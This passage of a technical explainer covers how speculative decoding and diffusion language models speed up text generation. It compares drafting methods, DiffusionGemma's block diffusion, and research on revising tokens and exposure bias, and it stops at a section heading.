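
If one pass of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time of a main-model pass, a round takes 1 + γc times as long as a main-model pass, and the speedup is the expected number of tokens per round divided by 1 + γc. The table uses α = 0.8 and c = 0.05. The last column shows how much arithmetic the main model does per output token, compared with ordinary generation.

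| Draft length γ | Tokens per main pass | Speedup | Main model's arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.44 | 2.2× | 1.2× |
| 4 | 3.36 | 2.8× | 1.5× |
| 8 | 4.33 | 3.1× | 2.1× |
| 16 | 4.89 | 2.7× | 3.5× |

The yield stays below 1/(1 − α), which is 5 tokens here, so drafting more than about eight tokens takes more time than the extra tokens save. With γ = 4, the maximum speed of the 70 GB model rises from 48 to about 134 tokens per second.

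Leviathan and colleagues tested three draft models with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter translation and summarisation model. These are their results for English–German translation, one sentence at a time, with greedy decoding and drafts of seven tokens.

| Draft model's parameters | Acceptance rate α | Relative time per pass c | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 0.75 | 0.02 | 3.4× |
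| 250 million | 0.80 | 0.04 | 2.8× |
| 800 million | 0.82 | 0.11 | 1.7× |

The largest draft model's predictions were slightly better than the smallest's, but each pass took more than five times as long. With ordinary sampling instead of greedy decoding, the three speedups were 2.6, 2.4 and 1.4.

Chen and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that took 14.1 milliseconds per token, with a 4-billion-parameter draft model that took 1.8 milliseconds. With drafts of four tokens, the time per token fell to 7.5 milliseconds for summaries written with top-p sampling and to 5.7 for computer code. The speedup on code, almost 2.5 times, exceeded the speed limit that memory sets for ordinary generation, because one reading of the weights now produced several tokens. About the same share of programs were correct with speculative decoding (47.0%) as without it (45.1%).

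### Ways to draft

A separate draft model works best when the main model is very large. Liu and colleagues paired Llama 3 70B with a model of about 1 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B with one of 0.6 billion. On school mathematics problems, the program kept 75% of the drafted tokens in the first pair and 81% in the second. The second pair still gained much less, because each draft pass took about 37.5% as long as a main pass, compared with 12.5% in the first pair. With their three-token drafts, the formula gives speedups of about 2.0 for the first pair and 1.4 for the second.

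Newer methods are designed to reduce the compute needed for drafting or make the drafts more accurate. The table lists the main ones, with the number of extra parameters for Qwen3-8B where Liu and colleagues or Sahoo and colleagues give it.

| Method | What writes the draft | How it drafts | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model | A smaller language model | One token at a time | 0.60 billion |
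| Copying | A search for matching phrases in the text so far | Several tokens at once | None |
| Multi-token prediction | Extra layers trained together with the main model | One or more tokens ahead | Part of the model |
| EAGLE-3 | A small network that reads the main model's internal results | One token at a time | 0.40 billion |
| DFlash | A small diffusion model that also reads them | Whole block in one pass | 1.05 billion |
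| Uno | The main model with extra diffusion weights | Whole block in one pass | 0.35 billion |

Drafting by copying earlier text needs no training and suits tasks whose output repeats much of the input. For example, when a user asks for a small change to a program, most of the answer is already in the prompt. On requests with a large overlap, copying gave up to 53% more speedup than EAGLE and EAGLE-3 with drafts of three tokens, and up to 100% more with drafts of five. On most other tasks it did worse.

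Multi-token prediction heads are extra layers that use the main model's internal results to predict tokens further ahead. They train alongside the main model, so they are ready when it is. Liu and colleagues measured them in GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on difficult science questions. The acceptance rate was 0.92 for the first drafted token, 0.68 for the second and 0.38 for the third, and the speedup was 1.3 to 1.8 times. The rate probably drops so steeply because the public release includes only the head for the first token, and the program has to reuse it for the others.

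EAGLE-3 also starts from the main model's internal results, but its network is trained after the main model is finished. It can draft a tree of alternatives instead of a single sequence, so a wrong guess on one branch doesn't end the round. On school mathematics problems with one request at a time, Liu and colleagues found that checking a tree of 21 tokens instead of a sequence of three raised the speedup of Qwen3-8B from 1.65 to 1.85 times. But the main model rejected more than 90% of the tokens in the tree, compared with about 58% in the sequence.

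DFlash and Uno draft a whole block in one pass, so they choose its tokens separately and can produce "New Angeles". When the main model checks this draft, it gives "Angeles" a probability of 0 after "New", so the program replaces it with "York". In the two-city example, the second drafted word is right half the time, but the output contains only real cities. The missing dependence between the drafted words therefore reduces speed but not correctness. It may also be one reason the acceptance rates of parallel drafters fall at later positions in a block, a problem Google DeepMind mentions in its report on DiffusionGemma.

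### Uno: diffusion weights as the drafter

Uno, introduced by Sahoo and colleagues in September 2026, adds a small set of diffusion weights to every layer of an autoregressive model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The added weights are low-rank adapters, which are pairs of narrow matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix.

To draft a block, Uno puts random tokens after the last real one and runs the model once. The original weights alone produce the first new token, so Uno always keeps it. The original and diffusion weights together predict the rest. A second pass, with only the original weights, checks the draft using the rule of Leviathan and colleagues. A round takes two full-sized passes and yields at least two tokens, so in the worst case Uno writes one token per pass, the same as ordinary generation.

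Training freezes the original weights and adjusts the diffusion weights to reduce the total variation distance between the drafted and original next-token probabilities. The acceptance rate β equals 1 minus this distance, so training directly raises the number of drafted tokens that pass checking. For Qwen3-8B, training took about 32 hours on 32 H200 chips.

With blocks of four, Uno produced an average of 3.9 tokens per round over 12 benchmarks, while EAGLE-3 and DFlash each produced 2.1. Uno's rounds take longer, though, because its drafter is as large as the main model. The table therefore gives total tokens per second relative to ordinary generation, using each method's best setting at each load.

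| Requests at once | EAGLE-3 | DFlash | Uno |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64× | 2.10× | 2.53× |
| 8 | 1.22× | 1.88× | 2.10× |
| 16 | 1.26× | 1.71× | 1.97× |
| 32 | 1.34× | 1.58× | 1.74× |
| 64 | 1.35× | 1.46× | 1.57× |

Sahoo and colleagues report speedups of up to 3 times, but the largest in these measurements is 2.5 times. Uno's developers ran all the tests themselves. They also set each method to accept its average number of tokens in every round, which keeps the answer lengths equal but leaves out the variation in real text. There is good evidence that Uno preserves the output distribution. Over the 12 benchmarks, accuracy averaged 76.4% with an early version of Uno for Qwen3-8B and 76.6% with ordinary generation, a difference well within the margin of error.

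Faster generation also helps with reinforcement learning, which requires a model to write large numbers of answers. Uno sped up the whole process by up to 40%. This training changed only the original weights, so the diffusion weights could have become out of date, but the number of tokens per pass fell by only 6%.

### When the gains shrink

Speculative decoding helps less with large batches because it relies on idle arithmetic units, which batching keeps busy. With 64 requests and drafts of four tokens, each pass covers 64 × 5 = 320 positions, more than the estimated 295 at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Beyond that point, checking a draft token that is later rejected slows every request in the batch. If arithmetic were the only limit, speculative decoding with an acceptance rate of 0.8 would be slower than ordinary generation, because the main model would process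 five positions for every 3.36 tokens it produced.

Speculative decoding gives a smaller speedup as the batch grows, but measurements differ on how much smaller. In tests by Liu and colleagues, EAGLE's speedup on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 1.73 to 1.21 times as the batch grew from 1 to 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a steeper fall for programming agents running on Qwen3-8B. EAGLE-3 was more than 2.5 times as fast as ordinary generation with one request, but speculative decoding was slower than ordinary generation with batches larger than 32.

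Draft settings probably explain part of the difference. With 64 requests, Sahoo and colleagues measured 4,944 tokens per second for EAGLE-3 with short drafts, 3,662 for ordinary generation, and 1,969 for EAGLE-3 with trees of up to 32 tokens. Liu and colleagues found that drafting trees of 21 tokens was slower than ordinary generation on every task once the batch size reached 64, while drafting sequences of three tokens still sped up generation.

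Shorter drafts are therefore better on a busy server, but *JS$^2$* (2026) reports that even drafts of a single token can slow generation down when the load is high enough. This threshold depended on the chip. Drafting still sped up generation on a data-centre A100 at batch sizes where it had begun to slow down a consumer RTX 4090.

On a real server, the batch size depends on traffic rather than being set directly. Kong (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, estimates it with Little's law, by which the average number of requests in progress equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time each one takes. If four requests arrive every second and each takes 10 seconds, about 40 are in progress. Kong's model separates the time that depends on load from the time that doesn't, and it accurately predicts the measured delays, including the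 smaller speedup from speculative decoding at high load.

*Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes a system that uses extra computing power for drafting. It was almost five times as fast as ordinary generation on average and about 30% faster than the best existing speculative methods, with the largest gains at small batch sizes.

Better drafting could also reduce wasted work. Liu and colleagues found that checking took between 42% and 95% of the running time, and much of that was spent on tokens that the program then rejected. They simulated a perfect predictor that chose the better method, copying or EAGLE, at every position and set the draft length to the number of tokens the main model would accept. The speedup on Llama 3.1 8B could then reach 4.9 times. Practical systems will gain less, because no real predictor is perfect and the simulation left out some of the overhead of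 switching between the two methods.

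## How do diffusion language models write text, and how do they compare?

A diffusion language model starts from a block of masked or random tokens and turns it into text over several passes, working on many positions at once. Researchers train it by damaging real text and having the network restore it. Several recent models write block by block and never change a finished block, so they are still autoregressive between blocks. The best-documented example is DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind made from an autoregressive model. For a single user it writes about seven times as fast as the original, but it scored lower on all 20 benchmarks that its developers ran.

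### Damaging text and learning to restore it

Diffusion language models adapt a method from image generators, which learn to remove random noise from a picture a little at a time. Text is harder to damage gradually, because no word is halfway between "cat" and "dog". Early attempts added noise to the vectors that represent the tokens. According to Google DeepMind, the results often drifted away from the vectors of real tokens, and rounding to the nearest token then produced unrelated words. Most later models damage the tokens themselves, although Dieleman reports that the vector approach is becoming popular again in 2026.

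There are two common ways to damage tokens. In this example, each method changes two of the four words, and □ stands for a mask.

| Method | Damaged text |
|---|---|
| None | The cat sat down |
| Masking | The □ sat □ |
| Random replacement | The harbour sat eleven |

DiffusionGemma's training damages text by random replacement. For each block of training text, a program picks a damage level t between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with probability t by a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Unlike masking, which shows the network which tokens are missing, this method requires the network to also identify which tokens are wrong.

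For masked models, Li and Cai (2025), in *A Convergence Theory for Diffusion Language Models*, give the usual training loss. If a text has L tokens and the program has masked m of them, the loss is

loss = (L / m) · sum over masked positions i of −log p(x_i | visible tokens)

Training averages this over many texts, amounts of masking and random choices of positions. Suppose the input is "The □ sat □" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "down" 0.25. The two terms are 0.69 and 1.39, which add to 2.08, and multiplying by L/m = 4/2 gives 4.16. This factor scales the sum to the length of the whole text, so a lightly masked text counts as much as a heavily masked one.

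If a program masks and restores one token at a time, this loss equals the next-token loss for the whole text, averaged over every possible order of filling in the tokens. The chain rule works in any order, so the program could fill in the four words from left to right, from right to left or in any of 22 other orders.

A diffusion language model has to learn to predict tokens in every order, while a left-to-right model can focus on one. Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, a report from Nvidia, give this as a main reason why diffusion models need substantially more training data to reach the same accuracy.

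### Refining a text over several passes

To write with a masked model, the program starts with nothing but masks and repeats three steps:

1. Run the network once to get probabilities for every masked position.
2. Choose some of the masked positions and draw a token for each one separately.
3. Keep those tokens, and go back to step 1 if any masks remain.

Suppose the text should be either "New York won easily" or "Los Angeles won easily". Two passes are enough if the program chooses well which positions to fill in each pass.

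| Pass | Text before the pass | Tokens filled in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ | "New" and "won" |
| 2 | New □ won □ | "York" and "easily" |

Filling in the first two positions together would bring back "New Angeles" and "Los York".

In this simple form, a masked model never changes a token once it has filled it in. With random replacement, every position always holds some token, so the program can replace any of them in any pass. Google DeepMind illustrates this with a calculation, 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², and a prompt that asks for the answer before the reasoning. The autoregressive model, Gemma 4, wrote −1, worked through the steps, found −25 and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but changed it to −15 in the next pass and then to −25, while it was developing the reasoning later in the same block. It finished in five passes.

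Both models had their reasoning mode switched off. With it on, Gemma 4 could have worked out the sum before answering, so the example mainly shows an advantage for outputs that must state the conclusion first.

### How many passes does a text need?

Filling in more tokens per pass takes fewer passes but loses more of the dependence between tokens. Li and Cai proved a limit on this loss. Let s be the largest number of tokens that the program fills in during any one pass, rounded up to a power of two. Then the KL divergence between real text and the model's output, averaged over the random choice of positions, satisfies

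KL ≤ (s − 1) / L · (I1 + I2 + ... + IL) + E

Here I1 is the mutual information between the first token and all the others, which is how much knowing the rest of the text reduces the uncertainty about that token. The other terms are defined in the same way, except E, which is the error from imperfect training.

In the two-city example, each word removes all the uncertainty about the other, so I1 and I2 are both 1 bit. With perfect training, filling in both words together gives a limit of (2 − 1)/2 × 2 = 1 bit, which equals the loss calculated earlier. Filling in one word at a time gives a limit of zero.

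The limit is usually looser than that. With the four coins that must show exactly two heads, any three determine the fourth, so each coin has 1 bit of mutual information with the rest.

| Coins filled in per pass | Passes | Actual error (bits) | Li and Cai's limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.42 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the program fills in the same number of tokens in each of T passes, s is about L/T, so the first part of the limit is roughly proportional to 1/T. More passes do not reduce E.

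Li and Cai also proved that for some schedules the error falls no faster than 1/T. Other schedules do much better. For example, a program could fill in tokens one at a time and leave one large batch for the last pass. This produces almost no error, because by then the visible text mostly determines the remaining tokens, but it takes almost as many passes as ordinary generation. Li and Cai conjecture that the 1/T rate holds whenever the batches are similar in size.

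The theorem covers masked models that choose positions at random and never revise a token. DiffusionGemma chooses positions based on the certainty of its predictions and can revise tokens, so the limit does not apply to it directly.

### Why current systems write block after block

The loop described above needs a fixed number of positions, but nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. It also has to process the whole text in every pass. An autoregressive model avoids this with a key-value cache. In a diffusion model without a causal mask, changing one token can change the keys and values of all the others, so the program can't simply reuse them.

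Block diffusion deals with both problems, and Kuleshov (2026), in *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model*, presents it as the way to generate text of flexible length. The program refines one block until it is finished, adds it to the prefix and starts on the next. It stops when a block contains the end token. If B1, B2 and B3 are the blocks, the probability of the text is

p(B1, B2, B3) = p(B1) · p(B2 | B1) · p(B3 | B1, B2)

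Block diffusion applies the chain rule to blocks instead of tokens. Positions inside a block can depend on each other in both directions, but a finished block never changes, so the program can store its keys and values. With a block length of one token, the method becomes ordinary autoregressive generation.

DiffusionGemma generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, with about 12 passes per block. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes four blocks, or about 48 passes, plus three more to add the first three blocks to the cache. The total is about 51 passes, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary autoregressive model. However, DiffusionGemma must generate the blocks in order, and a mistake in a finished block stays in the prefix.

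### How DiffusionGemma decides which tokens to keep

In each pass, the network predicts all 256 positions, and the program draws a token for each. The program then sorts the positions by entropy, from most to least certain, and accepts each token as long as the entropies of the positions before it total no more than 0.1. An invented block of six tokens illustrates the rule.

| Entropy of the token | Sum of the entropies above it | Accepted? |
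|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.07 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.47 | No |
| 0.90 | 1.07 | No |

The rule follows from the upper limit on total correlation described earlier, which is the sum of the separate entropies minus the largest one. For the four accepted tokens, this limit is 0.07, so choosing them separately can lose at most that much, by the model's estimate. The group can safely include one uncertain token because the others are not uncertain enough to conflict with it.

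The program fills the remaining positions with new random tokens and runs the network again. This pass predicts every position, including those the program has already accepted, and takes the previous pass's predictions as an extra input. The program also lowers the temperature from 0.8 to 0.4 over the passes, so sampling is more random in early passes than in later ones.

Refinement stops when the average entropy falls to 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same as in the previous pass, or after 48 passes. The number of passes depends on the task. Google DeepMind counted about 9 passes per block for school mathematics and 17 for competitive programming, both with reasoning switched on. Copying data into a rigid format took only two or three.

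### Turning an autoregressive model into a diffusion model

Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by further training Gemma 4 26B A4B, an open autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. This further training had two stages, which together used less than 10% of the tokens used to train the original model.

In the first stage, the model learned to restore damaged blocks. It did this well with up to 192 passes per block, but with a maximum of 48 it often started reasoning soundly and then fell into a repetition loop. The loop made the next tokens easy to predict, so the entropy collapsed and the stopping rule ended the block too early.

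The second stage used reinforcement learning to reward good answers while training the model to reach them in fewer passes. Output rose from 5 to nearly 20 tokens per pass, the average score on two hard benchmarks rose by 10 points, and answers became almost half as long. Some loops remain, and in rare cases the model still writes "the the the".

### What the speed costs

Google DeepMind compared DiffusionGemma with the model it came from. The middle column shows DiffusionGemma's scores when it generates one token at a time, which it can still do with the same weights. All the scores are with reasoning switched on.

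| | DiffusionGemma, in blocks | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service by an agent) | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 |
| Tokens per second, one request | 1,479 | 204 | 204, or 303 with multi-token prediction |
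| Average length of answer, in tokens | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 |

The gap is tiny on easy tests and large on hard ones. With the same weights, writing one token at a time recovers 15 of the 19 missing points on AIME, so much of the gap comes from how the model writes rather than from lost knowledge. AIME is a small test, however, and the recoveries on other tests are smaller.

DiffusionGemma also saves time by writing shorter answers. At these rates, its average answer takes about 2.7 seconds, compared with about 24 seconds for Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction. But the extra tokens in Gemma 4's answers are mostly reasoning, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that the shorter answers make DiffusionGemma somewhat less accurate. Google DeepMind also attributes the lower scores partly to the short first stage of training and to starting from autoregressive weights.

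This is a fairer comparison than most. The two models have nearly the same design, and the researchers timed them on the same chip, an Nvidia H100, at the same 8-bit precision. The figure of 303 tokens per second is the weakest part. It comes from a different set of prompts, and multi-token prediction produced only 1.4 tokens per pass, while the same report puts the best speculative decoding at 3 to 6. If Gemma 4 gained as much as Qwen3-8B did from Uno, about 2.5 times, it would reach roughly 510 tokens per second, and DiffusionGemma would still be almost three times as fast.

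The comparison is also for one request at a time, when the memory limit leaves most of the chip's arithmetic units idle. DiffusionGemma uses this idle capacity to process 13 positions for every token of output, because it writes each block of 256 tokens in 12 passes and needs one more to store it. A busy server has no such spare capacity, and at around 32 simultaneous requests the autoregressive model produces more text in total. That number may change, since Google DeepMind had not yet tuned its software for large batches.

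Each pass is also slower than it would be in some other models. For a single token, each layer of Gemma 4 uses 8 of its 128 specialised sub-networks (experts). A block of 256 tokens uses about 84 different experts, so the chip has to read many more weights. A model without experts would avoid this. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) promised a speedup of up to four times in the launch announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, a more cautious figure than the report's.

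### Comparing the diffusion models with one another

Google DeepMind also tested three other diffusion models. The last column matters as much as the scores.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 | Tokens per second | How the speed was obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 | One H100, 8-bit |
| Mercury 2, high effort | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 | Public service, hardware unknown |
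| LLaDA 2.1 Flash, 100 billion parameters | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 | Eight B200s, 16-bit |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, 14 billion parameters | 40.0 | 47.0 | 28.6 | 49 | One H100, 16-bit |

Mercury 2, a commercial model from Inception, scored better than DiffusionGemma on all three tests and better than Gemma 4 on two, so writing in parallel does not by itself prevent strong results. The speeds are harder to compare because Google DeepMind estimated Mercury 2's speed through a public service that may have been handling many users at once, while DiffusionGemma had a chip to itself. Inception has not published the model's size, so outsiders cannot tell how much computing power each token takes.

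The figure for Nemotron is the least fair in the table. Nemotron ran with 16-bit numbers, which Google DeepMind estimates typically make a model about 1.5 times slower than 8-bit ones. It generated 49 tokens per second at 1.79 tokens per pass, so each pass took roughly 37 milliseconds. An H100 can read 14 billion 16-bit weights in about 8 milliseconds, so slow software probably explains much of the remaining time.

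The test also used a mode that Nemotron's developers don't consider its best. The model can write one token at a time, refine blocks by diffusion, or draft a block by diffusion and then check it token by token, as in speculative decoding. Fu and colleagues found the last mode the most effective way to use the diffusion predictions when few requests are running, but they recommend writing one token at a time on a busy server. In their own tests, the 8-billion-parameter version produced six times as many tokens per pass as Qwen3-8B and ran four times as fast, with similar accuracy. They used a newer chip, the GB200, so these speeds aren't directly comparable either.

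Training a model to predict the next token can also help it write by diffusion. Nemotron's loss is the next-token loss plus 0.3 times a diffusion loss. To measure the effect of each part, Fu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens and tested it on coding and mathematics. Adding the next-token loss raised its average score in diffusion mode from 62.8% to 70.3%. Adding the diffusion loss barely changed its score when writing one token at a time, at 72.6% compared with 72.5% on a wider set of tests.

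They also estimated that, with a perfect rule for accepting tokens, the diffusion mode would yield 76.5% more tokens per pass than drafting and checking, though no known rule comes close to that.

### Larger models and models trained from scratch

Inception has since released Mercury 2.5 and, on October 19, Mercury 3. *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, from September 2026, reports a speed of 1,107 tokens per second. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, Mercury 3 is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury, accepts prompts of up to a million tokens and writes 1,068 tokens per second. Inception reports that Mercury 3 beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of tests while running four to eight times as fast.

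That is the strongest evidence so far that diffusion models keep improving as they grow. But Luna and Haiku are models built for speed, so the result doesn't show that diffusion matches the most capable autoregressive models. Inception also says that it used Nvidia chips, but not how many. A company can keep a larger model equally fast by spreading it over more chips, so speed alone is weak evidence of cost. Prices give a rough idea of cost. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reports a price of $0.70 per million output tokens, halved at launch, which made the model cheaper on output than either rival.

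Other researchers train diffusion models from scratch, which avoids inheriting a design made for left-to-right writing. LLaDA, described in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), has 8 billion parameters, was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and uses no causal mask. Its successor, iLLaDA, is the same size but was trained on 12 trillion tokens. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that iLLaDA has the best average score among models of this kind, ahead of LLaDA and Dream.

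This is progress within one family of models, and it doesn't show whether training from scratch is better than converting an autoregressive model, as Google DeepMind did. iLLaDA was also trained on more than five times as much text as LLaDA, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from its new design and training schedule and how much came from the extra data.

### From coarse codes to fine ones

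Next-Concept Modeling, the October 2026 method that generates a text as layers of codes, needs less computation in its early passes than a diffusion model, which processes the full-length text in every pass.

The codes come from residual quantisation, which represents a number as a rough value plus a series of corrections. Suppose the number is 7.3 and the first list of allowed values is 0, 5 and 10. The nearest is 5, which leaves 2.3. If the second list is −2, 0 and 2, the nearest is 2, which leaves 0.3. A third list with finer steps might supply 0.25, for a total of 7.25. Kumbong and colleagues apply this to vectors instead of single numbers, and the early layers have fewer codes than the text has tokens.

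When the first network learns to encode text, the program often discards the finer layers, so the coarse ones have to carry real information. The program also replaces some of the earlier codes with random ones when the second network learns to generate the codes. This prepares the network for its own mistakes, much like scheduled sampling with random words.

Sudoku is a good test for this approach because every digit constrains many others. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that small models, with 25 to 29 million parameters, solved completely. Easy puzzles start with 40 digits filled in and hard ones with 30.

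| Model | Passes | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, greedy | 128 | 14.6 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| MDLM, a masked diffusion model | 128 | 92.0 | 77.1 | 30.2 |
| FMLM+, the best diffusion model tested | 16 | 97.7 | 92.8 | 81.3 |
| Next-Concept Modeling | 12 | 99.5 | 96.5 | 86.1 |

The comparison with the autoregressive model is lopsided because that model had to fill in the board in a fixed order without writing out any reasoning first, which was the hardest situation in the star-graph experiments. A chain of thought might help it a lot. Still, the results do show that a model that can work on the whole board at once needs far less help. DiffusionGemma solved no Sudoku puzzles at first, but after a little extra training on them, it solved 84% and needed about 11 passes per block instead of 41.

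Kumbong and colleagues timed their model only against other diffusion models. It was 21 times as fast as the strongest of these at writing short news-style text and 31 times as fast at summarising articles, with similar or better quality. They give no running times for the autoregressive model. The number of passes is a poor substitute, because an autoregressive model with a cache processes only one new token per pass.

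The number of passes does not reliably indicate quality. In one German–English translation test, a new continuous diffusion model called ELF scored 26.4 BLEU with 128 passes, compared with 25.2 for an autoregressive model, but ELF had 140 million parameters and the autoregressive model had 99 million.

The most useful result for larger models may be that Next-Concept Modeling needed less training. On the news-style text, its two networks together processed 13.4 billion tokens, about a fifth of the 66 billion that the diffusion models used. Kumbong and colleagues suggest that a fixed order, from coarse to fine, is easier to learn than the many orders a diffusion model must learn. They also found that text quality improved as the generating network grew from 97 million to 725 million parameters, though even the largest version is less than a tenth the size of iLLaDA.

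## Do models that write in parallel still depend on their earlier outputs?

A diffusion language model still depends on its earlier outputs because it reads its unfinished draft in every pass. It can repair some of its mistakes before a block is finished, but experiments show that it often keeps them. The order in which the program fills in tokens also matters, and the safest order is often close to left to right.

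### From earlier positions to earlier passes

An autoregressive model bases each token on the tokens to its left. A diffusion model bases each draft of a block on the previous draft. If D1, D2 and so on up to DK are the successive drafts, their joint probability is

p(D1, ..., DK) = p(D1) · p(D2 | D1) · ... · p(DK | DK-1)

The chain rule applies here too, with drafts in place of tokens. In DiffusionGemma, a block of 256 tokens depends on a chain of about 12 drafts instead of 256 single choices. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), only the current draft and a summary of the latest predictions pass from one step to the next.

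Within a pass, the program still samples each token separately. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this can cause local inconsistencies, which a later pass must repair.

Fixing a mismatched pair of words can take more than one pass. Suppose one pass has written "New Angeles" when New York and Los Angeles are equally likely. The next pass can detect that one word is wrong, but not which one. If the program redraws both words at once, it will write a nonexistent city again half the time. It has to keep one word, discard the other and wait for another pass. DiffusionGemma's acceptance rule does this. Each word has an entropy of 0.69, well above the limit of 0.1, so the rule accepts at most one of them and replaces the other with a random token.

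### Which models can revise a token?

Committing a token means fixing it so that later passes do not change it. Mann, Fhima and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blurring the Block Boundaries* that the way text is corrupted during training largely determines whether a model can revise a token.

| Method | What can happen to a token already filled in |
|---|---|
| Standard masked model, such as LLaDA | It never changes |
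| ReMDM, an add-on for masked models | The program can turn it back into a mask and fill it in again |
| LLaDA 2.1, trained with both kinds of damage | The program replaces it if the model gives another token a high enough probability |
| DiffusionGemma, trained on random replacement | Every pass predicts it again until the block is finished |

*Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) describes ReMDM, and *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) gives the rule for LLaDA 2.1. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) describes another approach, which trains a masked model to correct complete drafts as well as fill in masks.

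None of this applies to finished blocks, which DiffusionGemma never changes. Its average answer is 4,001 tokens long, or 16 blocks, so the first 15 are fixed by the time it starts the last one.

### Revising well takes training

In every pass, LLaDA's network predicts a token for every position, including those already filled in, but the standard program ignores its predictions for the filled ones. In *Revise, Don't Freeze*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that uses them. After each pass, it keeps only the most confident predictions and masks the rest. With 256 positions and 64 passes, it keeps 4 tokens after the first pass, 8 after the second and so on. An earlier token stays only if the model still predicts it with enough confidence.

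Without further training, this made LLaDA worse. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy with 64 passes fell from 55.3% to 48.0%. Many of the revisions switched a position back and forth between a word and a line break. At positions where the model had confidently filled in a wrong token, it predicted the same token again 70.1% of the time and the right one only 9.2%.

They then trained LLaDA for about 20 minutes on its own mistakes. The model filled in part of a masked text, the program kept its most confident guesses, and training rewarded the true token both at those positions and at the remaining masks. Scheduled sampling, the older remedy for exposure bias, leaves the model's wrong word in place and trains only what follows, while this method also teaches the model to replace the wrong word. Afterwards, the model kept its wrong tokens 17.0% of the time and recovered the right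 ones 50.2% of the time. GSM8K accuracy rose to 68.3%, but on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the new method scored 36.6%, compared with 39.2% for the original model with 256 passes and no revision.

Training on random replacement may not be enough either, because a model's own errors aren't random. In an example from *Targeted Remasking* (2026), a draft has "Japan" where "France" belongs, and the model then gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.91. A random word would be easier to recognise as an error. The paper recommends turning a suspect token back into a mask, since a mask is less misleading than a plausible wrong word. Yu and colleagues found some support for this. On 200 GSM8K problems, the untrained model scored 47.0% when the program could overwrite tokens directly and 63.0% when it could only turn them back into masks.

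Extra passes can also change many tokens without improving accuracy. *Sumi* (2026) introduces a model trained from scratch on random replacement and tests it with up to seven extra rounds of revision. Between 58% and 100% of the revision steps overwrote a token, but the model later undid most of these changes. At most 1% of the final tokens differed from the first draft, and accuracy did not change on any task. The model may have been near the limit of its ability.

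DiffusionGemma is more accurate when it can revise its tokens. Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026, *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*) froze each token as soon as the program first accepted it, and accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.5% over 2,361 problems from four tasks.

To save time, Mann and colleagues relied on the same ability. The last few tokens of a block take a disproportionate number of passes, so their program starts the next block before the current one is finished. The new block's first drafts may depend on words that later change, and revision then has to correct those drafts. DiffusionGemma wrote 11.5% more tokens per second this way, and its average score over ten benchmarks fell from 77.5 to 77.1, a change small enough to be noise.

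### Exposure bias in diffusion models

A masked model trains on real text with some tokens hidden, but in use the visible tokens are its own guesses. This is the same mismatch that autoregressive models have with their prefixes. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *MemDLM*, measured it by comparing two losses on the same answers:

1. For the first loss, the program masks part of the real answer, and the model predicts the hidden tokens.
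2. For the second, the model starts from a fully masked answer and fills it in itself until the same share of masks remains. It then predicts the remaining tokens of the real answer.

The exposure bias ratio is the model's loss when predicting from its own draft divided by its loss when predicting from real text. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts equally well from both. For a standard masked model, the ratio rose steeply as generation went on, and by the end the loss was substantially higher on the model's own drafts than on real text.

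The ratio probably overstates the harm, because it treats only one answer as right. If the real answer contains "New York" and the model's draft already contains "Los", the test penalises the model for predicting "Angeles", even if Los Angeles would have been just as good. The more the model has written, the more its draft can differ from the real answer without being wrong. He and colleagues avoided this in their study of autoregressive models by judging the quality of the continuation.

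Pei and colleagues' remedy simulates part of the process during training. Before each update, a small set of temporary weights adapts to a more heavily masked copy of the same text. With this training, the ratio rose much less, even without the temporary weights during generation. The extra step roughly doubled training time.

### Does the order of commits matter?

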